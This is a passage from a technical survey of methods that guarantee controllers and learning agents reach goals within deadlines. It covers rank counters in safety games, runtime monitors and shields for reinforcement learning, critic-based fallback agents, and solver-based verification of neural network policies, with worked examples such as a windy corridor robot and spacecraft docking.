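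Goeminne and Monmege instead assign a penalty to each move the controller rules out. A least penalty always exists, even where a most permissive strategy does not. But the measure is coarse. In the two-position game, if there is no way back from the target, the penalty for eventually ruling out the move that stays put is 1, whether the controller does so at the first visit or the hundredth.

### Adding a counter of remaining steps

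A deadline removes the problem because it turns arrival into a safety property. Let $r$ be the number of steps remaining, starting at $k$ and falling by 1 at each step. The forbidden situations are those with $r = 0$ and the goal not yet reached. Running the deletion algorithm on pairs $(s, r)$ removes exactly the pairs with $\mathrm{rank}(s) > r$. The most permissive strategy then follows from the usual rule for safety games: before the goal, allow an action in $(s, r)$ if and only if

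$$\mathrm{rank}(s') \le r - 1 \quad \text{for every possible next state } s'.$$

When the robot is in cell 3 of the corridor and $r = 5$, stepping and waiting are both allowed. Stepping leads to cell 2, which has rank 2, and waiting leads to cell 3 or cell 4, which have ranks 3 and 4. All three ranks are at most $r - 1 = 4$.

If the robot waits and the wind pushes it to cell 4, it must step forward in all four remaining steps and arrives exactly on time. If the air stays calm, the robot is still in cell 3 with $r = 4$. It must not wait again, because a gust could carry it to cell 4 with only three steps left, so it steps three times and arrives one step early.

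| Cell | $r$ | Worst cell after waiting | Rank of that cell | $r-1$ | May it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | no |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | no |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | infinite | 8 | no |

The fourth row shows that the robot can save its wait for later. If it steps twice from cell 3, it reaches cell 1 with $r = 3$ and may wait there. The last row shows that the rule also enforces safety. The robot may not wait next to the stairwell, however much spare time it has, because the stairwell's rank is infinite.

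The rule is also more flexible than a fixed number of waits because it depends on the slack, $r - \mathrm{rank}(s)$. A step leaves the slack unchanged, a calm wait lowers it by 1, and a gust lowers it by 2. With $r = 7$ in cell 3, the slack is 4, so the robot may wait twice if the wind blows each time, or three times if it stays calm.

Bernet and colleagues use the same technique for parity games, counting visits to unfavourable positions and treating overflow as a loss. For a simple reachability game, the counter counts steps, and its limit is the number of non-goal positions. This limit allows every memoryless winning strategy, because such a strategy never revisits a position before reaching the goal. If it did, the environment could repeat the loop forever.

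More complicated liveness requirements need more than a step counter. Neider, Rabinovich and Zimmermann (2012), in *Down the Borel Hierarchy*, study Muller games, where the winner depends on which positions a run visits infinitely often. They keep scores of how often the opponent has completed certain circuits, and rely on an earlier result that the winning player can always keep those scores at 2 or below. Forbidding a score of 3 therefore gives a safety game with the same winner. For a Muller game with $n$ positions, the safety game can have up to $(n!)^3$ positions, or about $5 \times 10^{19}$ when $n = 10$.

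### Why a strategy that is sure to arrive has a bound

If each step has only finitely many possible next states, a strategy that satisfies "eventually" also meets some deadline, even if no one stated one.

If a strategy always reaches the goal from a given starting state, and each run has finitely many one-step extensions, then there is a deadline by which every run reaches the goal. The proof uses the tree of all finite runs that the strategy allows and that have not yet reached the goal, where each run's children are its one-step extensions. If there were no upper limit on the arrival time, the tree would contain runs of every length and would be infinite. König's lemma says that an infinite tree in which every node has finitely many children contains an infinite path. (At least one of the root's children must have infinitely many descendants, and the same argument applies to that child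 and so on down the tree.) That path would be a run that never reaches the goal, which contradicts the assumption. The tree is therefore finite, and its longest run gives a deadline.

The deadline depends on the strategy. From cell 3, the strategy that waits at most $N$ times takes up to $3 + 2N$ steps, because each wait uses one step and can require another to undo the gust. This bound grows without limit as $N$ increases, which gives a second proof that the corridor has no most permissive strategy. The tree argument also applies to strategies that leave choices open, so a most permissive strategy would have a bound, and a strategy with enough waits would exceed it.

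Zhu and De Giacomo's own proof needs this step, though they don't state it. They assume that a most permissive strategy for "eventually $b$" exists and pick the behaviour it allows that produces $b$ latest, which exists only because the tree is finite. Delaying that behaviour by one step gives a winning strategy that the assumed one leaves out.

The question of bounds goes back to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess. He argued that a player who can force a win can do so in a limited number of moves, because the player could cut out any repetition of a position. Dénes König found a gap in this argument, which is that the opponent may respond differently when a position recurs. According to the American Mathematical Society's *Looking ahead*, König repaired part of the argument and László Kalmár repaired the rest a year later. Ranks avoid this gap because their definition covers every reply the opponent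 can make.

The argument fails for the door that always opens but may take any length of time. If the model sets the delay when the robot reaches the door, that state has infinitely many possible next states. If the model has only the states "shut" and "open", each state has finitely many next states, but the tree has a path where the door stays shut forever. Only a separate assumption excludes that run, and the lemma does not cover such assumptions.

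### What a deadline costs

The counter multiplies the number of states by roughly $k$, but a controller for a single deadline need not store them all. It can apply the rule using a table with one rank per state and the current value of $r$. Bernet and colleagues save memory in a similar way by storing only the largest winning counter value for each position.

Repeated requests need a larger model. If a robot has to answer three kinds of request within 40 steps each, every kind needs its own counter, with 41 values for the steps left and one for "nothing pending". That makes $42^3 = 74{,}088$ copies of the original model. A separate rank table for each kind is not enough, because driving towards one request may take the robot away from another.

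Limiting several resources at once also makes synthesis harder. Brihaye and Goeminne note that when only one quantity is counted per move, such as its duration, a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the lowest total that a strategy can guarantee, and the optimal strategy needs no memory. With limits on several quantities, such as time and battery charge, they prove that deciding whether a strategy exists is PSPACE-complete, and the strategy may have to remember how much of each it has already used.

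These figures assume that the graph already exists. When synthesis starts from a temporal-logic formula instead, the time can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length, even for general safety formulas. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015) identifies an exception. If the formula restricts only the start and each single transition, an algorithm finds the most permissive strategy in time linear in the number of transitions.

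Some deadlines are infeasible. If the starting state has rank 7, no policy can guarantee arrival within 5 steps, and a synthesis tool usually reports only that the requirement is unrealisable. With a single deadline, the engineer can use the rank to choose a feasible one. With several objectives that cannot all be guaranteed, the engineer has to decide which to give up. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice. One version of the method commits in advance to a largest set of objectives that it can guarantee together. Another aims to achieve as many as possible in the actual run, and a refinement of it adopts stronger guarantees if the environment makes them possible along the way.

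Whether a deadline is feasible can also depend on what has to happen after arrival. Suppose a robot is 3 steps from one dock and 7 steps from another, and the near dock ejects robots onto the stairs once they are charged. The robot can meet a deadline of 5 steps if it only has to stay safe until it docks, but if it has to stay safe forever, it can't use the near dock. An algorithm then has to solve the safety game first, which removes the near dock, and grow the layers only from the remaining goal states. This raises the rank from 3 to 7, so the deadline becomes infeasible. Growing the layers first would have produced a policy that docks on time but violates the safety requirement after charging.

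### Monitors that can only halt

Many systems have no synthesised controller, only a monitor that checks each step and stops the system if the next one would break a rule. Firewalls and operating-system access controls work this way. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. The monitor evaluates each run on its own, without information about what other runs are possible. It has to reject an unacceptable beginning even if a later step would have put things right, because the run might end before that step. Any rejection also happens after finitely many steps. Any requirement that fits all three conditions is a safety property. One of Schneider's examples is a shop that must deliver what a customer has paid for. A monitor can stop the shop from doing anything else after payment, but it can't make the shop deliver.

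Not every safety property can be enforced by a monitor that halts the system. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. This is a safety property, but halting the system doesn't stop the clock. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks. They show that a monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking the login, but can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because the violation happens at a tick, which the monitor can't prevent.

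Schneider says that if the limit counts execution steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by stopping the run before the limit. This is correct under his definitions, where a halted run is finite and never reaches the forbidden step. But it is little help to the robot's owner, because a robot that a monitor switches off at step 39 has not docked by step 40. Under the convention that a finished run repeats its last state forever, the robot has missed the deadline.

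Letting the system try a different action at the last moment doesn't help either, since there may be no acceptable action left by then. The counter rule intervenes earlier, when another wait would make the rank exceed the number of steps left. It needs the ranks, which come from a model of the environment, and the ability to make the robot step, and shields for learned agents can have both.

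## Restricting a learning agent's actions so that it reaches the goal

A learning agent changes its policy as it trains, and it sometimes tries actions at random to see what they do. A proof about one fixed policy would no longer apply after the next update. One solution is to restrict the agent's actions so that every remaining action is acceptable. The guarantee then holds for any learning algorithm, from the start of training.

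### Perkins and Barto: every available action makes progress

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to reaching a goal. An engineer designs a few controllers, and the agent only decides which of them to run next. The proof holds no matter which controllers the agent picks or why.

Let $T$ be the target set, $L$ a function that is positive outside $T$, and $\Delta > 0$ a fixed number. Their first theorem assumes that for every state $s$ outside $T$, every available action, and every possible next state $s'$,

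$$s' \in T \quad\text{or}\quad L(s) - L(s') \ge \Delta.$$

The agent then reaches $T$ within $\lceil L(s)/\Delta \rceil$ steps. This is the variant rule, except that $L$ must decrease under every available action, not just the one the policy picks. The proof needs no separate invariant because the condition covers all states outside $T$. The function $L$ also limits how far the agent can stray, since it never rises above its starting value on the way.

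In the windy corridor, with $L$ as the cell number, this condition rules out waiting and leaves only stepping, so the robot has nothing to learn. The method is useful when several actions make progress but earn different rewards. If the robot could also run two cells at a time, using extra battery charge, it could learn when running is worthwhile. It would still reach the goal from cell 5 within 5 steps, whatever it had learned.

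The second theorem covers chance. Suppose $L$ is at most $U$ outside $T$, and at each step the agent has probability at least $q$ of picking an action that makes the required progress with probability at least $p$. Then $n = \lceil U/\Delta \rceil$ successes in a row always suffice, and the probability that the agent is still outside $T$ after $m$ blocks of $n$ steps is at most

$$(1 - p^n q^n)^m.$$

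This shrinks to zero, so the agent eventually arrives with probability 1, but Perkins and Barto note that this does not guarantee an absolute time limit. The bound can also be very loose. With $n = 3$, $p = 1$ and $q = 0.05$, the bound on the probability of failure takes about 110,000 steps to fall below 1%.

### What the restriction cost on a pendulum and a robot arm

Perkins and Barto's first test was a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth until it has enough energy to reach the upright position. An upright pendulum at rest has energy 2 in their units, so they set $L$ to 2 minus the energy. They designed two controllers that push in the direction of motion, one at full strength and one at half, and proved that running either one for a second adds at least a fixed amount of energy. Once the energy reaches 2, the motor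 switches off and the pendulum coasts upright.

The experiment compared four agents, with 25 training runs each. The first could use only the two energy-raising controllers. The second also had two constant pushes, left and right, which may or may not add energy. The third had only the constant pushes. The fourth had the constant pushes and a controller that balances the pendulum near the top, and it had to reach the upright position without the coasting rule. Trials ended after 900 seconds.

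| Agent's options | Reached the goal in first ten tests | Mean time, first ten tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-raising only | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| Energy-raising and constant | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s | timed out |
| Constant only | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s | timed out |
| Constant and balancing | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s | timed out |

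The restricted agent was the only one that never failed, but it ended up the slowest. Near the end of each swing, the pendulum moves slowly and gains little energy. A faster policy briefly pushes against the motion to turn the pendulum around sooner, but the restriction forbids this push because it temporarily lowers the energy. The restricted agent was still faster than the full-strength controller alone, which takes 24.8 seconds.

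The 35.2 seconds is a measured time, which the theorem does not guarantee. The proof shows that a minimum energy gain exists but doesn't calculate it, so the theorem establishes that there is a deadline without giving its value.

The second agent had a guarantee only during training, when it picked a random action 10% of the time. Perkins and Barto set $q$ to 0.1, but only two of the agent's four actions are certain to add energy, so their set-up justifies only 0.05. With either value, the agent eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. The guarantee ends when exploration stops, because the agent may then repeat a constant push that keeps the pendulum swinging below the top forever.

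A guarantee that an agent reaches its goal with probability 1 can be weak. In a noisy version of the task, random disturbances eventually carry the pendulum near upright whatever the agent does, so every agent has this guarantee. Yet in some 999-second tests, an agent that could apply only constant pushes or zero torque never got the pendulum near upright. An agent with controllers designed to return the pendulum there kept it near upright for more than a third of the time even in its worst test.

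For a simulated three-joint robot arm, Perkins and Barto built the restriction into the controllers. A modified controller runs as usual while it lowers $L$ fast enough. When it doesn't, it switches to a standard controller that always lowers $L$. Without noise, the longest test of the restricted agent took 10.9 seconds, while some of the unrestricted agent's tests timed out at 250 seconds. By the end of training, the unrestricted agent had a lower average cost (284 against 320), but the cost of its worst test was about 100 times that of the restricted agent's worst.

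The method requires someone to know the system's dynamics and find a suitable $L$. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that if the dynamics are known, the agent could learn in simulation, where failures do no harm. The restriction would still be valuable after training, because it applies to whatever policy the agent learns.

### Shields before and after the agent's choice

A shield restricts ordinary actions, so nobody has to design special controllers. It can act before the agent chooses, by offering only permitted actions, or afterward, by replacing a forbidden choice. Both methods can permit the same actions and provide the same guarantee. A shield that acts after the choice also works with a finished policy that nobody can inspect or retrain. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) traces shields back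 to the simplex architecture, where a dependable controller supervises an unreliable one. The paper's shield picks the replacement at random or by a ranking such as the agent's value estimates.

Most shields enforce only safety, so an agent can remain idle, like the corridor robot that stays safe by waiting forever. Training can encourage this. If docking earns too little reward to make up for the battery charge used in moving, the robot will learn to wait, and a safety shield will not intervene. A larger reward for docking may change the robot's behaviour, but it does not prove that the robot will reach the dock.

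Given a model and a deadline, the rule that compares a state's rank with the number of steps remaining is already a shield that guarantees the agent reaches the goal within $k$ steps. The shields described next don't count the remaining steps. They handle requirements that something happen eventually, or again and again, for which a most permissive strategy usually doesn't exist.

### Repairing a GR(1) specification when an assumption fails

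Georgescu and colleagues write their requirements in GR(1) (generalized reactivity of rank 1). A GR(1) specification requires the system to meet certain guarantees if the environment meets certain assumptions. The assumptions and guarantees can each include a condition on the initial state, a rule for every step, and conditions that must hold infinitely often, written $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\,J$. Synthesis takes polynomial time, far less than full linear temporal logic can require.

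The shield permits every action that obeys the step rules and stays in the winning region, so the agent can always still meet its recurring goals while the assumptions hold. But the paper states that the shield does not enforce those goals, and the agent may never meet them. "Liveness-preserving" in the title means only that meeting them remains possible.

The paper's main concern is an environment that breaks an assumption. Its first example is a mine pump. The pump has to run after high water and stay off after methane, because of the risk of an explosion. The engineer assumes that high water and methane never occur together, since the two rules would then conflict. If they do occur together, a checker detects the violation and pauses the agent, and the repair proceeds in steps:

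1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what just happened.
2. A synthesis tool checks whether the system can still meet its guarantees.
3. If it can't, the tool produces a strategy by which the environment would defeat them, and the learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees.
4. The tool builds a new shield from the repaired specification.

For the pump, the repair drops the assumption and requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues also added the goal that high water always clears eventually. This was impossible under the original assumptions because methane could persist forever. They therefore assumed that two consecutive steps without methane keep recurring, which gives the pump time to clear the water.

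No finite observation can refute that new assumption, so the checker can only warn that the last gap was a long time ago. If the engineer instead assumed a bounded version, with a two-step gap in every 30 steps, the checker could detect a violation, and a controller that pumped in every gap would clear the water within a fixed time.

Agents were trained under the original assumptions, then tested in an environment that violated those assumptions. With the repairing shield, the pump agent satisfied the repaired rules in every evaluation. An agent whose fixed shield enforced both original rules where possible never did. A fixed controller built from the repaired specification also satisfied the repaired rules, but its average reward was −1,018, compared with −765 for the learning agent. Success meant satisfying only the two pumping rules, which are safety properties, so the result doesn't show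 that high water always cleared.

The other test used the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but during evaluation it fell by two once the level reached 48. With the repairing shield, the submarine never ran out of oxygen, while agents with fixed shields built on the old oxygen rule almost always did. But the new rate made some divers unreachable in time, and according to the published repair log, the program deleted two of the rescue goals. The measure of success again covered only oxygen. The repair keeps the specification achievable, if necessary by removing goals the agent was meant to reach.

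### STARs: raising the probability of useful actions

In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026) enforce the goal as well. Their shields, called STARs (Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields), adjust the probabilities with which a trained policy chooses its actions during the run. They can enforce any requirement expressible in linear temporal logic. Using them requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

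The shield relies on a *strategy template*, which an algorithm computes from the game between agent and environment. It puts three kinds of restriction on actions, each tied to the state where the agent takes them:

- The agent must never take an *unsafe* action.
- It may take a *co-live* action only finitely many times.
- If it keeps returning to the states of a *live group*, it must keep taking actions from that group.

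The shield keeps a counter $c_a$ of how often the agent has taken each co-live action $a$. For each live group $H$, a counter $c_H$ records how many times the agent has visited the group's states since it last took one of the group's actions. If the policy gives action $a$ the probability $\mu(a)$, the shield changes it to the weight

$$w(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe,} \\ \mu(a) - \gamma\, c_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live,} \\ \mu(a) + \gamma\, c_H & \text{if } a \text{ is in live group } H, \end{cases}$$

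and leaves other actions unchanged. The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of enforcement. The shield then replaces negative weights with zero, rescales the rest to sum to 1, deletes every action whose probability is at most a threshold $\theta$, and rescales again. Without the threshold, a live action would become ever more likely but never certain.

In the corridor, a suitable template makes waiting in cell 5 unsafe and gives each of cells 1 to 4 a live group of its own, which contains only the step from that cell. A single group for all four would not work, because the robot could satisfy it forever by waiting in cell 1 and stepping back from cell 2. Suppose the policy waits with probability 0.8 in these cells, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\theta = 0.1$. After $c$ waits in a cell since the last step from it, the probability of waiting there is

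$$\frac{0.8}{1 + c}.$$

At $c = 7$ this equals the threshold, so the shield removes waiting from the allowed actions and the robot has to step. With $\gamma = 0.1$ the same thing happens after 70 waits.

This limits the number of waits in each cell, but the robot can take far longer to reach the dock. In the worst case, every wait brings a gust. From cell 4, the robot can spend 14 steps waiting seven times and returning from cell 5 seven times, then reach cell 3 on the fifteenth. Each wait in cell 3 can lead to another trip through cell 4, so getting from cell 3 to cell 2 can take $7 \times 16 + 1 = 113$ steps. By the same calculation, getting from cell 2 to cell 1 can take 799 steps, and getting from there to the dock can take 5,601. A robot that starts in cell 3, whose rank is 3, may therefore need 6,513 steps. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the worst case is over 49 million steps. Such a run requires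 very unlikely choices by the policy as well as the worst possible wind, but a bounded guarantee has to cover it.

Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy satisfies its requirement, on every run in one version and with probability 1 in the other. If every run reaches the goal and each state has finitely many next states, König's lemma implies that some deadline exists for a given policy and fixed settings, but they do not calculate it. Their closest result is that suitable settings can make the agent visit the goal with any long-run frequency up to one divided by the number of states. A long-run frequency doesn't limit the time to the first visit or the length of any one gap between visits.

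Meeting deadlines also conflicts with changing the policy as little as possible. Anand and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the shield barely changes the probability of any short, acceptable sequence of events. In the corridor, this requires a small $\gamma$, which increases the worst-case arrival time. Because $\gamma$ can change during a run, an operator could keep it low in normal use and raise it after an alarm, when the agent has to reach a safe place quickly.

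### Three tests of STARs

FactoryBot is a set of 383 grid worlds in which a policy trained for reward also has to keep visiting a target area. During 100,000 steps in each world, raising $\gamma$ increased visits but reduced reward, and the loss was steeper when the reward lay far from the target. Anand and colleagues also tried simply adding randomness to the policy. This produced far fewer visits at a similar reward, and visits stayed low however much randomness they added.

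Experiments in *Overcooked-AI*, a game in which two simulated cooks share a kitchen, tested whether the method scales. The shield makes the cooks keep producing soups that follow an extra recipe. The game graphs had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states. A shield is computed only once, before use, and this took up to about an hour.

The third test, LunarLander, has no proof. The lander's state has eight continuous dimensions, but the shield's model was a 60 by 60 grid of positions in which each action moves the lander by one cell. Real thrusters don't work that way, so the theorems do not apply. The trained policy could land safely but had not learned to aim for the landing pad. A safety shield blocked it from leaving the area or landing elsewhere, but did not guide it to the pad. In 200 simulated landings per version, the lander hit the pad 10.5% of the time without a shield, 31% with the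 safety shield and 87% with STARs and a well-chosen $\gamma$. Successful landings took 5,868 steps on average without a shield, 8,082 with the safety shield and 4,650 with STARs. The 87% is good evidence that even a crude model can steer a policy, but 26 of the 200 landings with STARs still missed the pad.

### Falling back on a policy that reaches the goal

An engineer may already have a policy that reaches the goal, but slowly or wastefully. Letting a learner take over occasionally could stop the system from reaching the goal. *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (2024) points out that arbitrary switching between two stabilising policies may not stabilise the system. Similarly, if one policy drives a robot to a dock at the east end of a hall and another drives it to a dock at the west end, a robot that alternates between them may never reach either dock.

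Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), in *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning*, avoid this by limiting how often the learner can take over. Their agent has a *critic*, a network that estimates future reward, and in their tasks rewards are negative away from the goal. At each step the agent tries to update the critic so that its estimate for the current state is at least $\nu$ above the last accepted value. If it succeeds, it stores the new value and the learner acts. Otherwise it keeps the old value and the baseline policy acts.

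The critic must keep the predicted cost positive away from the goal, so the learner can't go on succeeding forever. If the first accepted value is $\Lambda_0 \ge \nu$, the number of successful updates is at most

$$\hat{T} = \frac{\Lambda_0 - \nu}{\nu}.$$

After that, the baseline has sole control. A further option lets the learner act despite a failed update, but with a probability that shrinks at every step, so that with probability 1 it does so only finitely often. This implies the main theorem, that if the baseline gets arbitrarily close to the goal with probability at least $1 - \eta$, so does the combined agent. The theorem holds even if the critic is badly wrong. The critic's predicted cost works like a variant function, but it counts down the learner's turns rather than the distance to the goal.

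The main theorem therefore gives no arrival time, even if the baseline has one. An appendix adds a bound under stronger conditions. If the baseline approaches the goal at a known rate and the extra learner actions are switched off, the combined agent takes at most $\hat{T} + 1$ times as long as the baseline, again with probability at least $1 - \eta$. The factor arises because each turn by the learner may interrupt the baseline just before it finishes. With $\Lambda_0 = 10$ and $\nu = 0.5$, $\hat{T}$ is 19, so if the baseline needs 40 steps, the combined agent may need 800. The proof measures the baseline's time from the starting distance, although the learner may carry the agent farther away. Using the baseline's longest time from any state the learner could take it to is safer.

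Osinenko and colleagues tested the agent on six simulated control tasks. It learned much faster than six standard algorithms and matched or beat their final scores, even though the researchers had pretrained those algorithms to try to match the baseline's performance. *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees* (2024), a companion study with a mobile robot, stresses that the method, unlike a shield, never makes an action permanently unavailable. With a small enough $\nu$, the agent can explore any finite sequence of actions without interruption, but a small $\nu$ also makes $\hat{T}$ large and therefore makes any deadline later.

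*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) applies the idea to an already trained policy. The wrapper keeps the learned policy, its critic and the fallback policy fixed, and at each step it uses the critic's estimate and a random number to decide which policy acts. It inherits the fallback's goal-reaching property. If the fallback's expected distance to the goal shrinks at a uniform rate, the paper also gives probability bounds on when the agent enters a region around the goal and stays there. The wrapper doesn't check for unsafe states on the way, so it provides no reach-avoid guarantee.

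### Which methods guarantee a deadline

| Method | What it guarantees about arrival | Does it give $k$? |
|---|---|---|
| Perkins and Barto, every action makes progress | Certain | Yes, $\lceil L(s)/\Delta \rceil$ |
| Perkins and Barto, progress by chance | Probability 1 | Only a probability of arriving by each step |
| GR(1) shield with repair | None; the remaining goals stay achievable | No |
| STARs, every run satisfies the requirement | Certain | A deadline exists, but the paper does not calculate it |
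| STARs, satisfaction with probability 1 | Probability 1 | No |
| Osinenko and colleagues | At least the baseline's probability of getting arbitrarily close | Only if the baseline has a known rate |
| Malaniya and colleagues | Inherited from the fallback | Probability bounds under a rate condition |

Only the first method directly guarantees a deadline, because its function decreases at every step. STARs count visits without a live action, and the critic-based agent counts the learner's turns, so converting either count into a number of steps requires a further argument.

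A baseline policy can also guarantee a strict deadline if we know its worst-case arrival time $B(s)$ from each state and which next states are possible. With $r$ steps left, a shield allows the learner's action only if $B(s') \le r - 1$ for every possible next state $s'$, and otherwise lets the baseline act. This is the counter rule with the baseline's time in place of the rank. If $B(s_0) \le k$, the agent arrives within $k$ steps whatever the learner does. For example, if the baseline needs at most 40 steps from the start and the deadline is 60, the learner has 20 steps of slack for detours, and a baseline with a shorter worst-case time would leave more.

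## Checking a trained network with a solver

After training, the policy is a fixed function, and its owner may prefer to check it instead of putting a shield around it. The check uses a *solver*, a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Given a model of the environment, we can write a formula whose solutions are exactly the runs that miss the deadline.

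### A deadline as a logical query

Let $N$ be the network, $S_0$ the set of starting states and $G$ the set of goal states. Let $T(s, a, s')$ mean that the environment may move from $s$ to $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$. The formula is

$$s_0 \in S_0 \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1} T(s_i, N(s_i), s_{i+1}) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k} s_i \notin G.$$

The formula contains one copy of the network for each of the $k$ steps, so building it *unrolls* the run. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every run reaches the goal within $k$ steps, even if there are infinitely many starting states. If it is satisfiable, the values the solver finds describe a complete run that misses the deadline.

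One corridor policy steps in cells 1 to 3 but waits in cells 4 and 5. For a start in cell 3 and $k = 2$, the solver finds the run 3, 2, 1, which does not reach the goal. For $k = 3$ it finds no such run, which proves that the robot always reaches the goal from cell 3 within three steps. If $S_0$ also includes cell 4, the formula is satisfiable for every $k$, because the robot may stay in cell 4 forever. A policy that meets one deadline also meets every later one, so a binary search over $k$ can find the exact worst-case number of steps. For a reach-avoid requirement, the formula must also be satisfied by runs that enter an unsafe state before the goal.

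*Bounded model checking* searches all runs from the starting states up to a fixed length. It is usually used to find errors, because a search of the first 20 steps proves nothing about step 21. This limitation disappears when the goal has a deadline of $k$ steps, because the first $k+1$ states of each run show whether the agent reached the goal in time, and the remaining difficulty is the amount of computation the search needs.

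### Why the cost rises with k and with the size of the network

Many solvers for neural networks handle rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output $\max(0, x)$. Each ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so once the solver fixes a side for every ReLU, only linear constraints remain. But $n$ ReLUs allow up to $2^n$ combinations of sides, and $k$ copies of the network allow up to $2^{nk}$. Checking a single copy is already NP-complete. Solvers avoid most combinations by bounding each neuron's input, but these bounds tend to loosen with each additional copy.

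Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, wanted to verify a spacecraft controller with 40 ReLUs. In simulation, networks of similar size took 50 to 60 steps on average to dock. Unrolling 50 steps gives 2,000 ReLUs, and covering the longest run would take even more. They concluded that even the best solvers were unlikely to handle a problem of this size.

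### k-induction and whiRL 2.0

To prove that an agent never reaches a bad state, at any step, a solver can use *k-induction*. The $k$ in this name is the length of the sequences the solver examines and need not be a deadline, so call it the depth $m$ instead. The proof has two parts:

- No run from a starting state has a bad state among its first $m$ states.
- No sequence of $m$ good states, beginning anywhere, can lead to a bad state at the next step.

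Suppose state A leads to state B, B leads to the stairs, and nothing leads into A. The agent starts elsewhere, so it never reaches the stairs. The proof fails at depth 1 because B leads to the stairs, and at depth 2 because A leads to B and then to the stairs. It succeeds at depth 3 because no state comes before A. If A also led back to itself, the proof would fail at every depth and would need an invariant that excludes A.

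*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) presents whiRL 2.0, a tool built on this method. Its predecessor could find violations but rarely prove there were none. The new tool alternates between bounded model checking and k-induction, increasing the depth until one of them produces an answer or time runs out.

For liveness, whiRL 2.0 searches for $m$ consecutive states that are not good, starting from any state. This is the deadline formula with $k = m - 1$ and every state as a possible start. If the solver finds no such sequence, the agent reaches a good state within $m - 1$ steps from any state, and the same limit applies each time it leaves the good states. This is the one encoding in which the search depth gives a deadline. The drawback is that the property must hold even in states the agent never reaches.

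The main test was Aurora, a network with 48 ReLUs that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. It sees three measurements for each of its last ten decisions. Amir and colleagues proved two properties:

- If network conditions stay excellent, Aurora eventually raises the sending rate. The proof took a few seconds at $m = 2$, so at least one of any two consecutive decisions raises the rate.
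- If conditions stay poor, Aurora eventually lowers the rate. The proof took about 4.5 hours at $m = 5$, so at least one of any five consecutive decisions lowers it.

Consecutive inputs share nine of their ten past observations, which shortened these proofs. The tool requires the shared observations to match across copies of the network, which rules out many impossible sequences.

The other two systems needed little or no unrolling. Pensieve picks the resolution of streamed video. For the case where each 4-second piece of video takes 4 to 15 seconds to download, the tool proved in about 20 minutes, at depth 1, that Pensieve lowers the resolution before the download ends. DeepRM assigns jobs to a computing cluster. The solver proved within seconds that when the queue holds identical jobs, DeepRM always gives a higher probability to starting the second job than to waiting, even if the cluster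 has no free capacity and starting a job is a mistake.

### Docking a spacecraft: what the solver proved

In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) applied k-induction to the docking problem. A small spacecraft, the deputy, has to enter a square with sides of 0.7 m centred on another spacecraft, the chief. The network takes the deputy's position and velocity in two dimensions as input and sets the thrust along each axis. The orbital equations are linear for a fixed time step, so the solver Marabou can handle formulas that combine them with ReLUs.

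The original controller had two layers of 256 neurons. Checks were slow, and in many regions the solver found counterexamples at every depth tried. In one counterexample, the deputy started less than a metre from the chief and flew steadily away before turning back. To make the network easier to check, the researchers reduced each layer to 20 neurons, used ReLUs throughout, and rewarded reductions in the *Manhattan distance* $d = |x| + |y|$, which is easier for the solver than the straight-line distance.

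Even the new controller sometimes moves the deputy away from the chief, so $d$ alone is not a variant. Let $v = |\dot x| + |\dot y|$ measure speed in the same way. The property they checked is that after $m$ steps, for some fixed $\delta > 0$,

$$d_m < d_0 - \delta \quad\text{or}\quad v_m < v_0 - \delta.$$

Along each axis, the study covered positions up to 25 m from the chief and velocities up to 0.2 m/s. It split this box into 25 regions and split a region further whenever the solver ran out of time, ending with 71. For each region, the solver tried depths from 1 to 20 until it found one that worked for every state in the region.

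It succeeded in all 71 regions. The depth ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. Half the regions took less than 2 seconds each, but the slowest took about 72 minutes. The average was 194 seconds, which implies a total of about 3.8 hours. Regions near the chief were the hardest.

### Does a docking deadline follow?

Mandal and colleagues show that if this property holds in every state, the deputy eventually moves towards the chief. If the distance never decreased, the speed would have to fall by more than $\delta$ at least once every $m$ steps and would eventually become negative, which is impossible.

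The argument also gives a number. The distance must decrease at some step within

$$m \left\lceil \frac{v_0}{\delta} \right\rceil$$

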